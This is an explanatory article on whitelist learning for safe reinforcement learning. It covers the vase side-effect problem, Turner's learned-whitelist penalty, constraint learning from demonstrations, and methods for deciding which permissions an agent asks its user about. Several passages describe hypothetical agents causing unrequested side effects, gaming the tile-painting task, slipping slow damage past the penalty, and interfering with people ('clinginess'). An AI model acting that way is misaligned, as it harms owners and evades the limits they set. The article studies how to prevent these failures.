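# Whitelist learning for safe reinforcement learning

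## What is a whitelist for a learning agent?

A whitelist, or allowlist, is a list of what an agent may do or change. Anything not on the list is either forbidden or penalized. An agent is a robot or program that chooses actions, and a learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such an agent can find ways to finish a task that its designers did not foresee and would not have accepted. A whitelist is meant to limit the agent to ways that a human has approved.

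In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is the quickest. The robot is doing what it is rewarded for, since its reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks.

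### Reward, value and the vase

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. In the vase room, a state specifies where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole, and an action is a step in one of four directions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

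The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. In a worked example from the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the task. An agent that gets there in 15 steps collects 0.99^15, about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps collects about 0.84. If the vase is on the 15-step route and the 17-step route goes around it, the robot breaks the vase for a gain of less than 0.02.

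Q-learning is a common way to find a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is its running estimate of the discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and η sets the size of the correction. The agent also acts at random a small fraction of the time to find out about actions it has not tried.

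The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for. Subtracting reward for breaking it would not deter the robot from other side effects, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since people probably prefer the room as they left it.

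In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) called explicit lists of safety constraints laborious and brittle. They built a small test of the gap between the reward an agent receives and what its designers intend. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, but a box is in the way. A second score, hidden from the agent, takes off a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot get it out. Because the agent sees only the first score, it has no incentive to avoid either outcome.

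### Blacklist and whitelist

A list of penalties for vases, sockets and walls is a blacklist, because it names what the agent may not do and allows the rest. The terms come from computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a *blacklist* as a list of items, such as computers or programs, already linked to malicious activity, and a *whitelist* as a list of items that an organisation has authorised to be present or active on a system.

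Leaving something off a blacklist permits harm, whereas the same mistake with a whitelist forbids something useful. If a blacklist covers the vase, the socket and the walls, but the room also contains an aquarium, the robot is allowed to smash the aquarium. If a whitelist lets the robot change only its own position and the position of the box, the robot is not allowed to open a closed door, even if its owner would not mind. An omission from a whitelist is also easier to notice, because the owner will complain on the first day if the box isn't delivered, while a gap in a blacklist can stay hidden until something breaks.

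That argument for whitelists is good in rooms full of things nobody has catalogued, but weaker where the dangers are few and familiar. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter with a built-in manoeuvre that takes over whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. They thought this approach worked well as long as the designers knew in advance everything that could go wrong.

A whitelist can also forbid the entire task, because some side effects are unavoidable. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it. If the rug covers the only way through and the whitelist does not allow the rug to get dirty, the robot cannot move the box through. A whitelist also does not protect against a bad entry. An owner who allows the robot to push tables also allows it, perhaps unintentionally,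 to push a table with a vase on top.

### What a list can hold

The most direct entries are pairs of a state and an action allowed in it. Stepping right is harmless in most of the room but breaks the vase from the square just to its left, so an entry has to specify both the square and the step. Such a list is easy to apply but long. A room of 10 by 10 squares with four possible steps needs 400 yes-or-no marks for the robot's position alone, and each additional relevant fact, such as whether the vase is still standing, at least doubles that number.

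A list can instead hold whole states. In the vase room, these would be all the situations in which the vase is intact. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a drone, which can try things freely when it is far enough from the ground for a person or a second control program to have time to rescue it. But an acceptable state can lead straight to an unacceptable one. When a robot is one pace from the vase and rolling too fast to stop, the vase is still intact. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes two sets. The safe set contains the states that meet every constraint now. The feasible set contains the states from which a particular policy will go on meeting them. The rolling robot's state is in the safe set but not the feasible set, so a list that includes it would not protect the vase.

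A whitelist of features can be much shorter than a whitelist of states. A feature is one fact about the world, such as the position of the box or the condition of the carpet. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine into more than a million states, but a list of the features needs only twenty entries. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts features by whether the agent knows it may change them (free), knows it may not (locked), or hasn't been told either way (unknown). The agent must treat unknown features as locked until it learns otherwise. For the robot, its own position and the box are free, the vase is locked, and the carpet is unknown, so for now it keeps off the carpet.

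The brevity of Zhang and colleagues' rule makes it blunt. The agent may never visit a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, so it can't move the vase aside and put it back afterwards, though most owners would think that sensible. Zhang and colleagues noted that a user might want finer rules, such as letting the robot move boxes only a short distance or leave inner doors open as long as the outer doors stay shut, but they left these out of their basic model.

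Finally, the entries can be kinds of change to objects, the form that the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed in 2018. Each entry has a direction, so "dirty floor becomes clean floor" allows mopping but not spilling. If the list omits "whole vase becomes broken vase", breaking any vase is a violation, even one the list's author never saw. A feature list would need an entry for each vase. But the agent must now be able to recognise a vase and tell when it has broken.

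### Forbidding a change or charging for it

Any of these lists can work as a hard restriction, which prevents the agent from acting off the list, or as a penalty, which allows such actions but reduces the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues mentioned three ways to impose their limit. A planner can search only among policies that never reach a forbidden state, a designer can delete the forbidden actions from particular states, or the reward can include a heavy penalty for unsafe states. The first two are hard restrictions. Programmers often implement the second method with an action mask, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden and removes the forbidden ones before the agent chooses.

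The two routes past the vase show the difference between a penalty and a hard restriction. With a penalty of 0.01 for breaking the vase, the direct route is still better, at about 0.85 against 0.84 for the detour. A penalty of 0.1 makes the robot take the detour and spare the vase. But in a larger building, where the direct route still takes 15 steps and the detour takes 55, the detour is worth only 0.58, and the robot breaks the vase despite the same 0.1 penalty. A penalty protects the vase only while it exceeds the gain from breaking it, so whoever sets the penalty has to guess at the gains in rooms they have not seen. A hard restriction protects the vase however long the detour is, but if there is no detour, the robot never delivers the box.

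Hard restrictions also require more knowledge than penalties. To keep the robot out of every state with a broken vase, something has to predict which actions lead there, and Zhang and colleagues assumed an agent with a complete and correct MDP. A penalty only requires a person or sensor to detect the breakage afterwards. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which covers safety methods drawn from control engineering, recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with car collisions or voltage limits in a power system, but warns that they need accurate models and lead to some excess caution. It recommends penalties in simulation, for constraints that express preferences, and for violations the system can recover from.

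### During learning and afterwards

Another weakness of a penalty is that a Q-learning agent learns about it only by incurring it. The entry for stepping into the vase falls only after the robot has done so. Even after the robot learns to prefer the detour, it still takes random steps. If it acts at random one time in ten, choosing evenly among four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping into the vase at each moment beside it. Over a hundred such moments, the chance of this happening at least once is about 92%.

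Safe exploration is the problem of learning a task without causing serious harm along the way. Amodei and colleagues wanted a cleaning robot to experiment with mopping strategies but never with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. An agent whose final policy is harmless may still have broken vases during training, so anyone who claims that an agent is safe needs to specify which period the claim covers. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment.

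A correct hard whitelist that is in place from the first step protects the learning period too. It has to stay in place afterwards, because a robot that could never step into the vase has learned nothing about doing so, and its table still holds the programmer's initial value for that action. Training in simulation makes this protection less necessary, since breaking a simulated vase does no harm. On this basis, the *Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using penalties to shape behaviour in training and a hard filter on actions once the agent is at work. This leaves the training period unprotected unless it takes place somewhere harmless.

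### Where the list comes from

The simplest way to make a whitelist is to write it by hand. For example, the list might allow the robot to change its own position and the position of the box. This works for one robot in one room but quickly gets tedious. Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to cover every feature, or assume that the agent already has common sense about cats and vases.

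An agent can also learn its whitelist from people. It might watch someone carry boxes and note which things changed, or ask whether the carpet may get dirty and record the answer. But human attention is limited. Amodei and colleagues observed that a learning agent may try too many things for a person to check, or try them too fast for a person to judge, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits for a reply.

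The remaining way to get a whitelist is to calculate it. Given a model of the room and a requirement such as "the vase never breaks", a program can work out the consequences of each action and permit only those that meet the requirement. Components called shields work this way. If the model is right, the program will not miss any square from which the vase is in danger. But someone still has to write the requirement, and "the vase never breaks" is a blacklist with one entry, so the calculated whitelist will permit actions that smash the aquarium but leave the vase intact.

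## How can an agent learn which changes to the world are permitted?

A robot that watches its owner tidy a room sees many things change, including shadows, positions and the water level in the vase. To learn a whitelist from this, it has to decide which differences count as changes. *Worrying about the Vase* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, June 2018) proposes that a change happens when an object becomes a different kind of object. The agent may make the changes it has seen in demonstrations and is penalized for any others.

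### Recording what changed

The agent first divides the scene into objects. For each object, it keeps a probability distribution over what it might be, because a camera and a classifier can rarely identify an object with certainty. In Turner's example, an object has a 0.5 probability of being a chair, 0.3 of being a phone and 0.2 of being a computer.

The agent watches demonstrations, such as videos of other agents making acceptable changes, and records what each object changed from and to. A video of someone washing up adds "dirty plate → clean plate" to the list. If the agent knows 100 categories, there are 9,900 possible changes from one category to another, but the owner needs to demonstrate only the few that the job involves. Turner hoped to avoid side effects with a small training set, which can be small because it doesn't need examples of bad changes.

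Demonstrations can permit more than the demonstrator intends, though. The list doesn't record the circumstances of a change, so someone who cracks an egg into a pan permits "whole egg → broken egg" for every egg. If that person also drops a glass on camera, "glass → shards" goes on the list too, unless someone cuts the accident from the video.

### Paying for unlisted changes

At each time step, the agent compares its current beliefs about an object with its beliefs one step earlier. Suppose it believed that the thing on the table was a vase with probability 0.8, shards with probability 0.1 and something else with probability 0.1. The robot bumps the table, and the probability of "vase" falls to 0.1 while that of "shards" rises to 0.8, so 0.7 of the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". Because no demonstration contained that change, the agent receives a penalty proportional to 0.7.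 If the owner had permitted tipping vases over, and 0.5 of the probability had moved to "vase on its side" and only 0.2 to "shards", the penalty would be proportional to 0.2.

Turner wrote the result as a new reward function:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

Here R is the original reward and W is the whitelist. A Q-learning agent can use R̄ in place of R with no other changes. If the agent in the vase room loses 1 point for each unit of probability that moves along an unlisted change, breaking the vase lowers the direct route's score from about 0.86 to about 0.2, and the detour scores much higher. Choosing the right penalty per unit is a separate problem.

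The action a does not appear in the penalty, so the penalty is the same whether the robot breaks the vase with its arm or with the box, and nobody has to foresee the method. But the penalty also applies when a person breaks the vase, which gives the agent a reason to stop people from breaking it, a fault called clinginess. In a follow-up two weeks later, Turner combined the whitelist with an estimate of which changes would have happened without the agent.

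One commenter on the original post worried that an agent could avoid the penalty by being certain in advance that it would break the vase, because its beliefs would then not change. Turner replied that the agent compares its beliefs about the object at one moment with its beliefs at the next, not with its expectations, so it is still penalized for breakage it fully expected.

Sensor noise can also change the agent's beliefs when nothing has happened. A flicker in the camera might lower the probability it assigns to "vase" from 0.80 to 0.75, and an agent penalized for every such shift would lose reward even while standing still. Turner's agent therefore reduces each penalty according to the probability that noise caused the shift. For example, suppose readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation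 of about 0.07. A drop of 0.7 is ten standard deviations, which noise practically never produces, so the agent receives nearly the full penalty. A drop of 0.05 is ordinary, so the penalty is almost zero. This means the agent can also avoid most of the penalty for damage that happens slowly enough, because each small change looks like noise.

Turner expected an agent with some foresight to learn to avoid actions that would probably lead to unlisted changes, though he did not present the penalty as a method of safe exploration. He suggested training a neural network to predict both an action's value and the changes likely to follow.

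### Direction and chains

Each whitelist entry permits a change in one direction only, so an owner can permit "shards → mended vase" without permitting the reverse. Some other measures of an agent's impact ignore direction, such as adding up how far every particle has moved. By that measure, mending a vase is as bad as breaking it, since the particles travel the same distance.

Turner also described the list as closed under transitivity, meaning that if it contains a → b and b → c, it also contains a → c. If an owner accepts that a dirty plate may become soapy and a soapy plate may become clean, it makes little sense to penalise an agent whose dishwasher turns dirty plates directly into clean ones. The agent could reach the same result in two steps without a penalty.

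A commenter pointed out that this holds only if the agent can take both steps with little effort. When the middle step is difficult, a penalty on the direct change still has an effect. Turner agreed that the longer route might take more time or resources, but thought that someone who accepts both steps should not object to the result. The commenter suggested that a program could easily fix the problem by adding all the missing shortcuts to the list.

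Those shortcuts are only as sensible as the categories they are built from. Suppose one video shows a person tearing up junk mail, which the agent records as "letter → scrap paper", and another shows the same person lighting the stove with scrap paper. The program adds "letter → ash", and the agent may now burn any letter it finds. The category "letter" was already too broad, because it covers both junk mail and a will, but the shortcut lets the agent destroy the will in one step instead of two.

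### Measuring how similar two changes are

For Turner, the real question was which objects can change and in what ways, and he regarded categories as a rough way to answer it. His second version replaces them with positions in a latent space. A neural network can turn an image of an object into d numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space. If the network is well trained, similar objects tend to lie close together.

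The agent now stores each demonstrated change as a pair of points, one for the object before the change and one for the object after. When it observes an object moving from z₁ to z₂, it looks for the stored pair that fits best:

Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

The minimum is over all pairs (z_start, z_end) on the whitelist, and d is the straight-line distance. Turner suggested picturing each listed change as a one-way wormhole. The agent is penalized for the distance from the object's old position to the entrance and the distance from the exit to its new position.

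Suppose the space has two dimensions and the only listed change is a dirty plate at (1, 1) becoming a clean plate at (1, 4).

| Observed change | From | To | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty plate becomes clean | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 0 |
| Dirty bowl becomes clean | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Clean plate becomes dirty | (1, 4) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Vase gathers a little dust | (5, 5) | (5, 5.1) | 9.8 |
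| Vase becomes shards | (5, 5) | (9, 2) | 13.9 |

The agent has never seen anyone wash a bowl, but its penalty for doing so is much smaller than for dirtying a plate or breaking a vase. The dusty vase in the fourth row has hardly moved, yet its penalty is 9.8, because the formula measures how far a change is from the nearest permitted one and ignores how large the change is. Turner offered the formula as only one possibility. A simple fix is to use the distance the object moved as the penalty whenever it is smaller than the formula's result. The penalty would then be 0.1 for the dusty vase, still 2 for the bowl, and 5 for the broken vase.

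Chains of changes also become harder to handle, as Turner acknowledged. Suppose the list also lets a clean plate at (1, 4) become a stacked plate at (1, 6). An agent that takes the plate from dirty to clean and then from clean to stacked incurs no penalty. If the plate goes from dirty to stacked in a single step, the best-fitting entry is 2 away, so the agent is penalized for combining two permitted changes.

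### Does every pair of tile colours need its own entry?

The commenter who raised the point about chains was more worried about generalisation. To let an agent paint any tile any colour, a list of categories needs "red tile → blue tile", "blue tile → red tile", "red tile → yellow tile" and so on. Ten colours make 90 entries, and no one will demonstrate them all. With closure under transitivity, ten demonstrations that run in a ring, from red to blue to yellow and so on back to red, generate all 90, but none of those entries covers an eleventh colour.

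The latent space helps with new colours. If a red tile is at (0, 0), a blue one at (1, 0) and a yellow one at (0, 1), and the whitelist contains only the change from red to blue, then painting a red tile yellow has a dissimilarity of about 1.4. Turner claimed only that listing one paint job reduces but does not remove the penalty for others.

The commenter's harder case was an AI that controls traffic lights. Permission to repaint a tile should probably extend to painting it back, but permission to turn a red light green should not extend to turning a green light red. The formula does not distinguish these cases. The penalty for reversing a listed change is never more than twice the distance between the change's start and end, so when those are close together the penalty is small, however much the direction matters to people. Turner accepted the objection and did not see how to get reasonable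 generalisation in such cases, though he was unsure how serious the problem was.

The latent-space version needs fewer whitelist entries because it assumes that the distance between points reflects how much the difference matters to people. Turner thought it reasonable to suppose that nearby points represent similar objects, and called for more investigation. Even if that is right, it isn't quite enough, because a signed contract looks almost the same as an unsigned one, and a network trained to describe images may not place them far apart.

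Generalising broadly also weakens a protection that Turner valued. He imagined an agent with a can of blue spray paint that has to find the shortest path of blue tiles. It could cheat by painting red tiles blue, but a whitelist without "red tile → blue tile" would penalise that heavily. If the owner has permitted painting in general, the agent can cheat with little penalty.

### A test in small grid worlds

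Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than 5 by 5 squares. He compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with one that also had the whitelist penalty. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible, and the task reward did not penalize breaking objects in the way.

Turner simulated the classifier without a camera, drawing its confidence in each object's true category from a normal distribution with mean 0.8, cut off at 0 and 1. There were eight noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. At the highest level, the confidence falls below 0.45 in about 2% of draws.

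The ordinary Q-learner always reached the goal but broke more than 80 objects over the 100 worlds at every noise level, while the whitelist agent broke almost none. At what Turner called reasonable levels of noise, the whitelist agent finished every world without side effects. As the noise increased, it began to fail some worlds, at most 10 of the 100, probably because random dips in confidence looked like damage and the agent was penalized for moves that had broken nothing.

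The result shows that, given objects, categories and a suitable list, the penalty makes a Q-learner go around things instead of through them. It is weak evidence about rare accidents, since even a perfect record in 100 worlds is compatible with an accident rate of about 3%. The simulated noise was also easier to handle than the errors of a real classifier, which can mislabel the same glass bowl with high confidence every time the bowl appears at the same angle. The two measures Turner reported, objects broken and worlds failed, do not test the part of the proposal that most needs testing, which is whether a list learned from videos would contain the right entries.

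### What the agent must already know about objects

Turner listed the method's assumptions without asserting that they hold. The agent's representation of the world must divide into separate objects at a single level of detail, so the agent need not track a forest, its trees and their bark all at once. Some things, such as a field or the sky, may not be objects, and Turner allowed for leaving some of them out.

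The categories must also cover most of the harm an agent could do, directly or indirectly. Pollution is his example of indirect coverage. An agent might have no category for clean or dirty air, but polluted air changes many things it does have categories for, and the agent is penalised for those changes. The latent-space version needs a slightly weaker assumption, that the space captures most of the relevant side effects. Both versions need the agent to keep dividing up the world in the same way and to recognise an object as the same one after it has been out of view.

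With whitelist learning, the owner doesn't have to name every feature of the world beforehand, as they would with a feature list. Turner doubted that such features carry over to real rooms, where a door can be unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar, and someone has to decide which of these counts as open. He also noted that his method works without a complete model and in environments with some randomness, and that it can accept a small unlisted change for a large reward. However, like any penalty, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to its list.

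By October 2019, Turner had given up the premise behind whitelist learning, that impact is mainly a matter of objects changing their identity. Turner named losing one's keys among the harms this idea misses.

### Later work on learning from demonstrations

Little work since Turner's 2018 post has followed it in learning a list of permitted changes to objects. Most researchers who learn safety limits from demonstrations try to recover what is forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that people have reasons for their detours. If a person carries a box around the carpet when crossing it would be quicker, crossing the carpet is probably forbidden. The program must be given the quantity the person was trying to minimise and a model of how the system moves. It then generates routes that score lower on that quantity than the demonstrated one,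 labels them unsafe, and looks for a forbidden region that is consistent with both the safe and the unsafe routes.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) removed the need for a known model of motion. Its method learns a model from the demonstrations and uses it to simulate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, so no robot has to carry out the unsafe behaviour. But the method still relies on experts who come close to the best safe behaviour. If a person avoids the carpet out of habit, the method wrongly infers that the carpet is forbidden. Any method that infers prohibitions from detours also depends on the demonstrations containing those detours. If the aquarium was never on a route that would have earned more reward, the demonstrations contain no detour around it, and the agent has no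 evidence that it should leave the aquarium alone.

The nearest thing to a learned whitelist is a method by Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected totals for a set of features, such as how often it crosses the carpet or uses the lift. Then they permit any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

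f(π) = λ₁ f(π₁) + … + λₖ f(πₖ), where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

Suppose one demonstration averages four carpet crossings a day and no lift rides, and another averages six lift rides and no crossings. The agent may average two crossings and three rides a day, because that is halfway between the demonstrations. It may not average four crossings and six rides, even if the owner wouldn't mind, because no average of the two demonstrations gives those numbers. The method assumes that every safety limit applies to a weighted sum of the features. If the demonstrations stay under such a limit, so does any average of them, so every permitted policy is safe. Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

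This behaves like a whitelist in an important respect. If no demonstration breaks a vase, the total for broken vases is zero in every demonstration and therefore in every average of them. Unlike Chou and colleagues' method, it doesn't require anyone to know what the demonstrators wanted. But the demonstrations have to be safe, and someone has to include broken vases among the features, which is the work Turner hoped to avoid.

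Lindner and colleagues tested the method in 10-by-10 grid worlds with limits on visits to certain squares, where it consistently produced safe policies. They also tested it at a simulated road junction, where the agent learned from cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight on. The agent stayed safe there too, but needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the search found no permitted policy, the car defaulted to standing still before the junction. Agents trained with methods that tried to infer a reward function from the same demonstrations drove tolerably but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

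Forbidding everything undemonstrated can leave an agent with very little to do. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe how this happens when a program judges a whole run at once. A classifier estimates how likely each step is to belong with the demonstrated ones, and the program multiplies the estimates. With 50 steps at 0.95 each, the product is below 0.08, so the program rejects the run even though every step looked fine. Their method judges single steps instead. When the agent is in an unfamiliar state, the method finds the closest demonstrated state and discourages the agent from valuing its action more highly than the action demonstrated there. Like Turner's search for the nearest listed change, this depends on a good measure of closeness. The agent can still pass through unfamiliar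 states and return to familiar ones, which a strict whitelist of demonstrated states would forbid.

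## What should the agent ask its human about?

An agent can ask its user about changes that the demonstrations didn't cover. But a house contains thousands of things that might change, and Zhang and colleagues ruled out asking about all of them because it would be unbearably tedious for the user. In their 2018 method, the agent works out which permissions could improve its plan and asks about a few of those.

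The agent's knowledge of free and locked features can be incomplete but not wrong, so the user doesn't mind changes to anything on the agent's free list. The agent treats unknown features as locked until it gets an answer, and Zhang and colleagues call the best policy under that rule safely-optimal.

### Finding the best plan without new permissions

The agent finds this policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. Those quantities are occupancy measures. The occupancy x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps counts as γ^t. The program is:

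maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀) for every state s′

and x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed

The first line is the agent's expected discounted reward. The second keeps the visits consistent, so the agent can be in a state only if it started there or reached it by taking an action. Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and δ is 1 for the starting state s₀ and 0 for all others. The third line is the whitelist, a hard restriction that sets the occupancy of every forbidden state to zero.

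The solution gives a policy directly. If x is 0.6 for stepping right from some square and 0.2 for stepping up, the agent steps right from that square three times out of four. The program can get large because it has one occupancy for each pair of a state and an action. Zhang and colleagues noted that approximate methods can handle larger problems but may lose the guarantee of safety.

### Which permissions could matter?

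In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Another goes through door d1, which is already open, and requires the robot to move box b1 or box b2 out of the way and open door d2. The slowest route goes around all the boxes and also requires opening d2. The building also has a box b3 and a closed door d3. The robot knows it may change its own position and the switch, but it doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, the boxes or the doors. The boxes might hold something fragile, and only the user knows what is in them.

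The robot should ask about the carpet, because its best plan is to cross it if that is allowed. If the carpet is off limits, the best plan is to move b1, or b2 if it can't move b1, and both plans require opening d2. Asking about b3 or d3 would waste the user's time, because whatever the user's other answers, some plan that doesn't touch them is at least as good.

The agent finds useful questions by imagining different answers and planning for each. A dominating policy is one that is safely-optimal under some combination of answers, and an unknown feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. The example has seven unknown features (three boxes, three doors and the carpet). Each can be free or locked, which gives 128 combinations. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, avoids planning for most of them. It starts by assuming that every unknown feature is free and finds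 which of them the best plan changes, then locks those features in various combinations and plans again.

| Features locked for this round | Best plan | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move b1 and open d2 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Move b2 and open d2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | None | None |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | Walk around the boxes and open d2 | d2 |

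The algorithm solves a linear program for only five of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features. It skips the rest because it can already infer their results. For instance, locking the carpet and b2 gives the same plan as locking the carpet alone, because that plan never touches b2. Zhang and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features, such as more boxes like b3, add no combinations.

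### Choosing what to ask in a single interruption

Next, suppose the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once to ask about at most k features. The user says whether each feature is free. Which features should the robot ask about?

Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here is the value the robot loses by asking one question when another would have served it better. If F is the set of features that are really free, and u(q, F) is the value of the robot's best safe plan after it asks q and hears the answer, then

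MR(q) = max [ u(q′, F) − u(q, F) ]

where the maximum is over every alternative question q′ and every possible F. The robot asks the q with the lowest MR.

In an example from a talk by Zhang and colleagues, with three carpets and k = 2, one pair of carpets has a worst-case regret of 10 and another has 1. A two-leg trip gives these regrets. On the first leg, the robot can cross carpet A at no cost, carpet C at a cost of 10, or the bare floor at a cost of 20. On the second leg, it can cross carpet B at no cost or the bare floor at a cost of 1.

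| Question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A is locked and C is free, so the robot pays 20 where it could have paid 10 | 10 |
| A and C | B is free, so the robot pays 1 where it could have paid nothing | 1 |
| B and C | A is free, so the robot pays 20 where it could have paid nothing | 20 |

Permission for B saves only 1 point, while C is a valuable fallback if the user says no to A. The agent therefore has reason to ask about C instead of B, even though the best possible trip crosses both A and B. Chain of Adversaries, a greedy method that Zhang and colleagues adapted from earlier work on recommender systems, asks about A and B.

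Checking every set of k features gets slow, so their algorithm, MMRQ-k, stops early when it can. For each question it considers, it finds the plan that would cause the most regret if the robot couldn't follow it, and adds that plan's features to a pool. Once no question drawn from the pool adds a new feature, the best question in the pool is the best overall. In a row of carpets where the early ones matter most, the algorithm can choose the first two after considering only three, however long the row is.

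### When does careful selection help?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets in random places. The robot started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a switch in the top right, moving up, right or diagonally up and right. Crossing a carpeted square carried no penalty, while crossing a bare one carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the best routes usually crossed carpet. The left column and top row were always bare, which guaranteed one safe route. They ran 1,500 trials and scored each question by its worst-case regret, on a scale from 0 for the best possible question to 1 for a useless one.

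MMRQ-k matched the brute-force search every time and took much less computing time as k grew. The greedy heuristic was faster still, and for small k it often found the best question too. When k was close to the number of relevant features, even random questions did well, because any question covered most of those features. Selecting the question mattered most for intermediate values of k. The advantage over random questions was largest with 10 relevant carpets and questions about four of them, which gives the robot 210 possible questions.

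MMRQ-k minimises worst-case regret, so it should do best when scored on worst-case regret. A second comparison, scored on average regret, is more informative. Each carpet was free with some probability p, and MMRQ-k still beat the greedy heuristic except when p was near 0 or 1. Questions rarely help if the user almost always says no, and being greedy is safe if the user almost always says yes.

A badly chosen question wastes the robot's time but doesn't make it unsafe, because the linear program alone determines what the robot may do, and it allows changes only to features that the user has freed. Zhang and colleagues could therefore recommend fast, approximate methods of choosing questions for larger problems.

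### Starting without a safe plan

If the robot could not walk around the boxes, it would have no safe plan to fall back on, and the 2018 method would not apply. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has permission for everything some plan needs, or has heard enough refusals to prove that no safe plan exists. The plan must also reach the goal, because otherwise standing still forever would count as a safe plan. The robot has an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and it tries to minimise the expected number of questions.

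The order of the questions matters. In one example, two routes lead to a switch. Both need permission for the same feature, a rug, which is free with probability 0.5. One route also needs a box and the other a door, each free with probability 0.6. A plausible heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it most likely to be free, which is the box.

- If the robot asks about the box first and hears yes (probability 0.6), it asks about the rug and is done after two questions. If it hears no, it asks about the door. A second no proves that both routes are closed, again after two questions, and a yes means it must ask about the rug as well, making three. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) = 2.24.
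- If it asks about the rug first, it is done after one question half the time, because a no closes both routes. Otherwise it asks about the box and, if that is locked, the door. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.

Zhang and colleagues found good orders for the questions by treating the task as two set-cover problems at once. The goal in a set-cover problem is to choose a few items so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs to find a locked feature on every route, and the routes here are {rug, box} and {rug, door}. To prove that a safe plan exists, it needs to find a free feature in every blocking set, which is a minimal group of features that would close all the routes if locked. The blocking sets here are {rug} and {box, door}. The robot can choose which features to ask about but not whether they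 are free, so each question might make progress on either problem.

Their simpler rule scores a question about a feature by its expected progress on both. It multiplies the chance of a yes by the share of unhit blocking sets that contain the feature, multiplies the chance of a no by the share of unhit routes that contain it, and adds the two products. The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while the box and the door each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the rug, which is the best choice.

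This rule can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the rug is free with probability 0.9, and the box and door with probability 0.1 each. An agent following the rule still asks about the rug first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Both routes are probably closed, though, and the quickest way to show that is to ask about the box and then the door. A second rule, which also takes into account how likely a safe plan is to exist, makes the agent ask in that order, and the average falls to 2.09.

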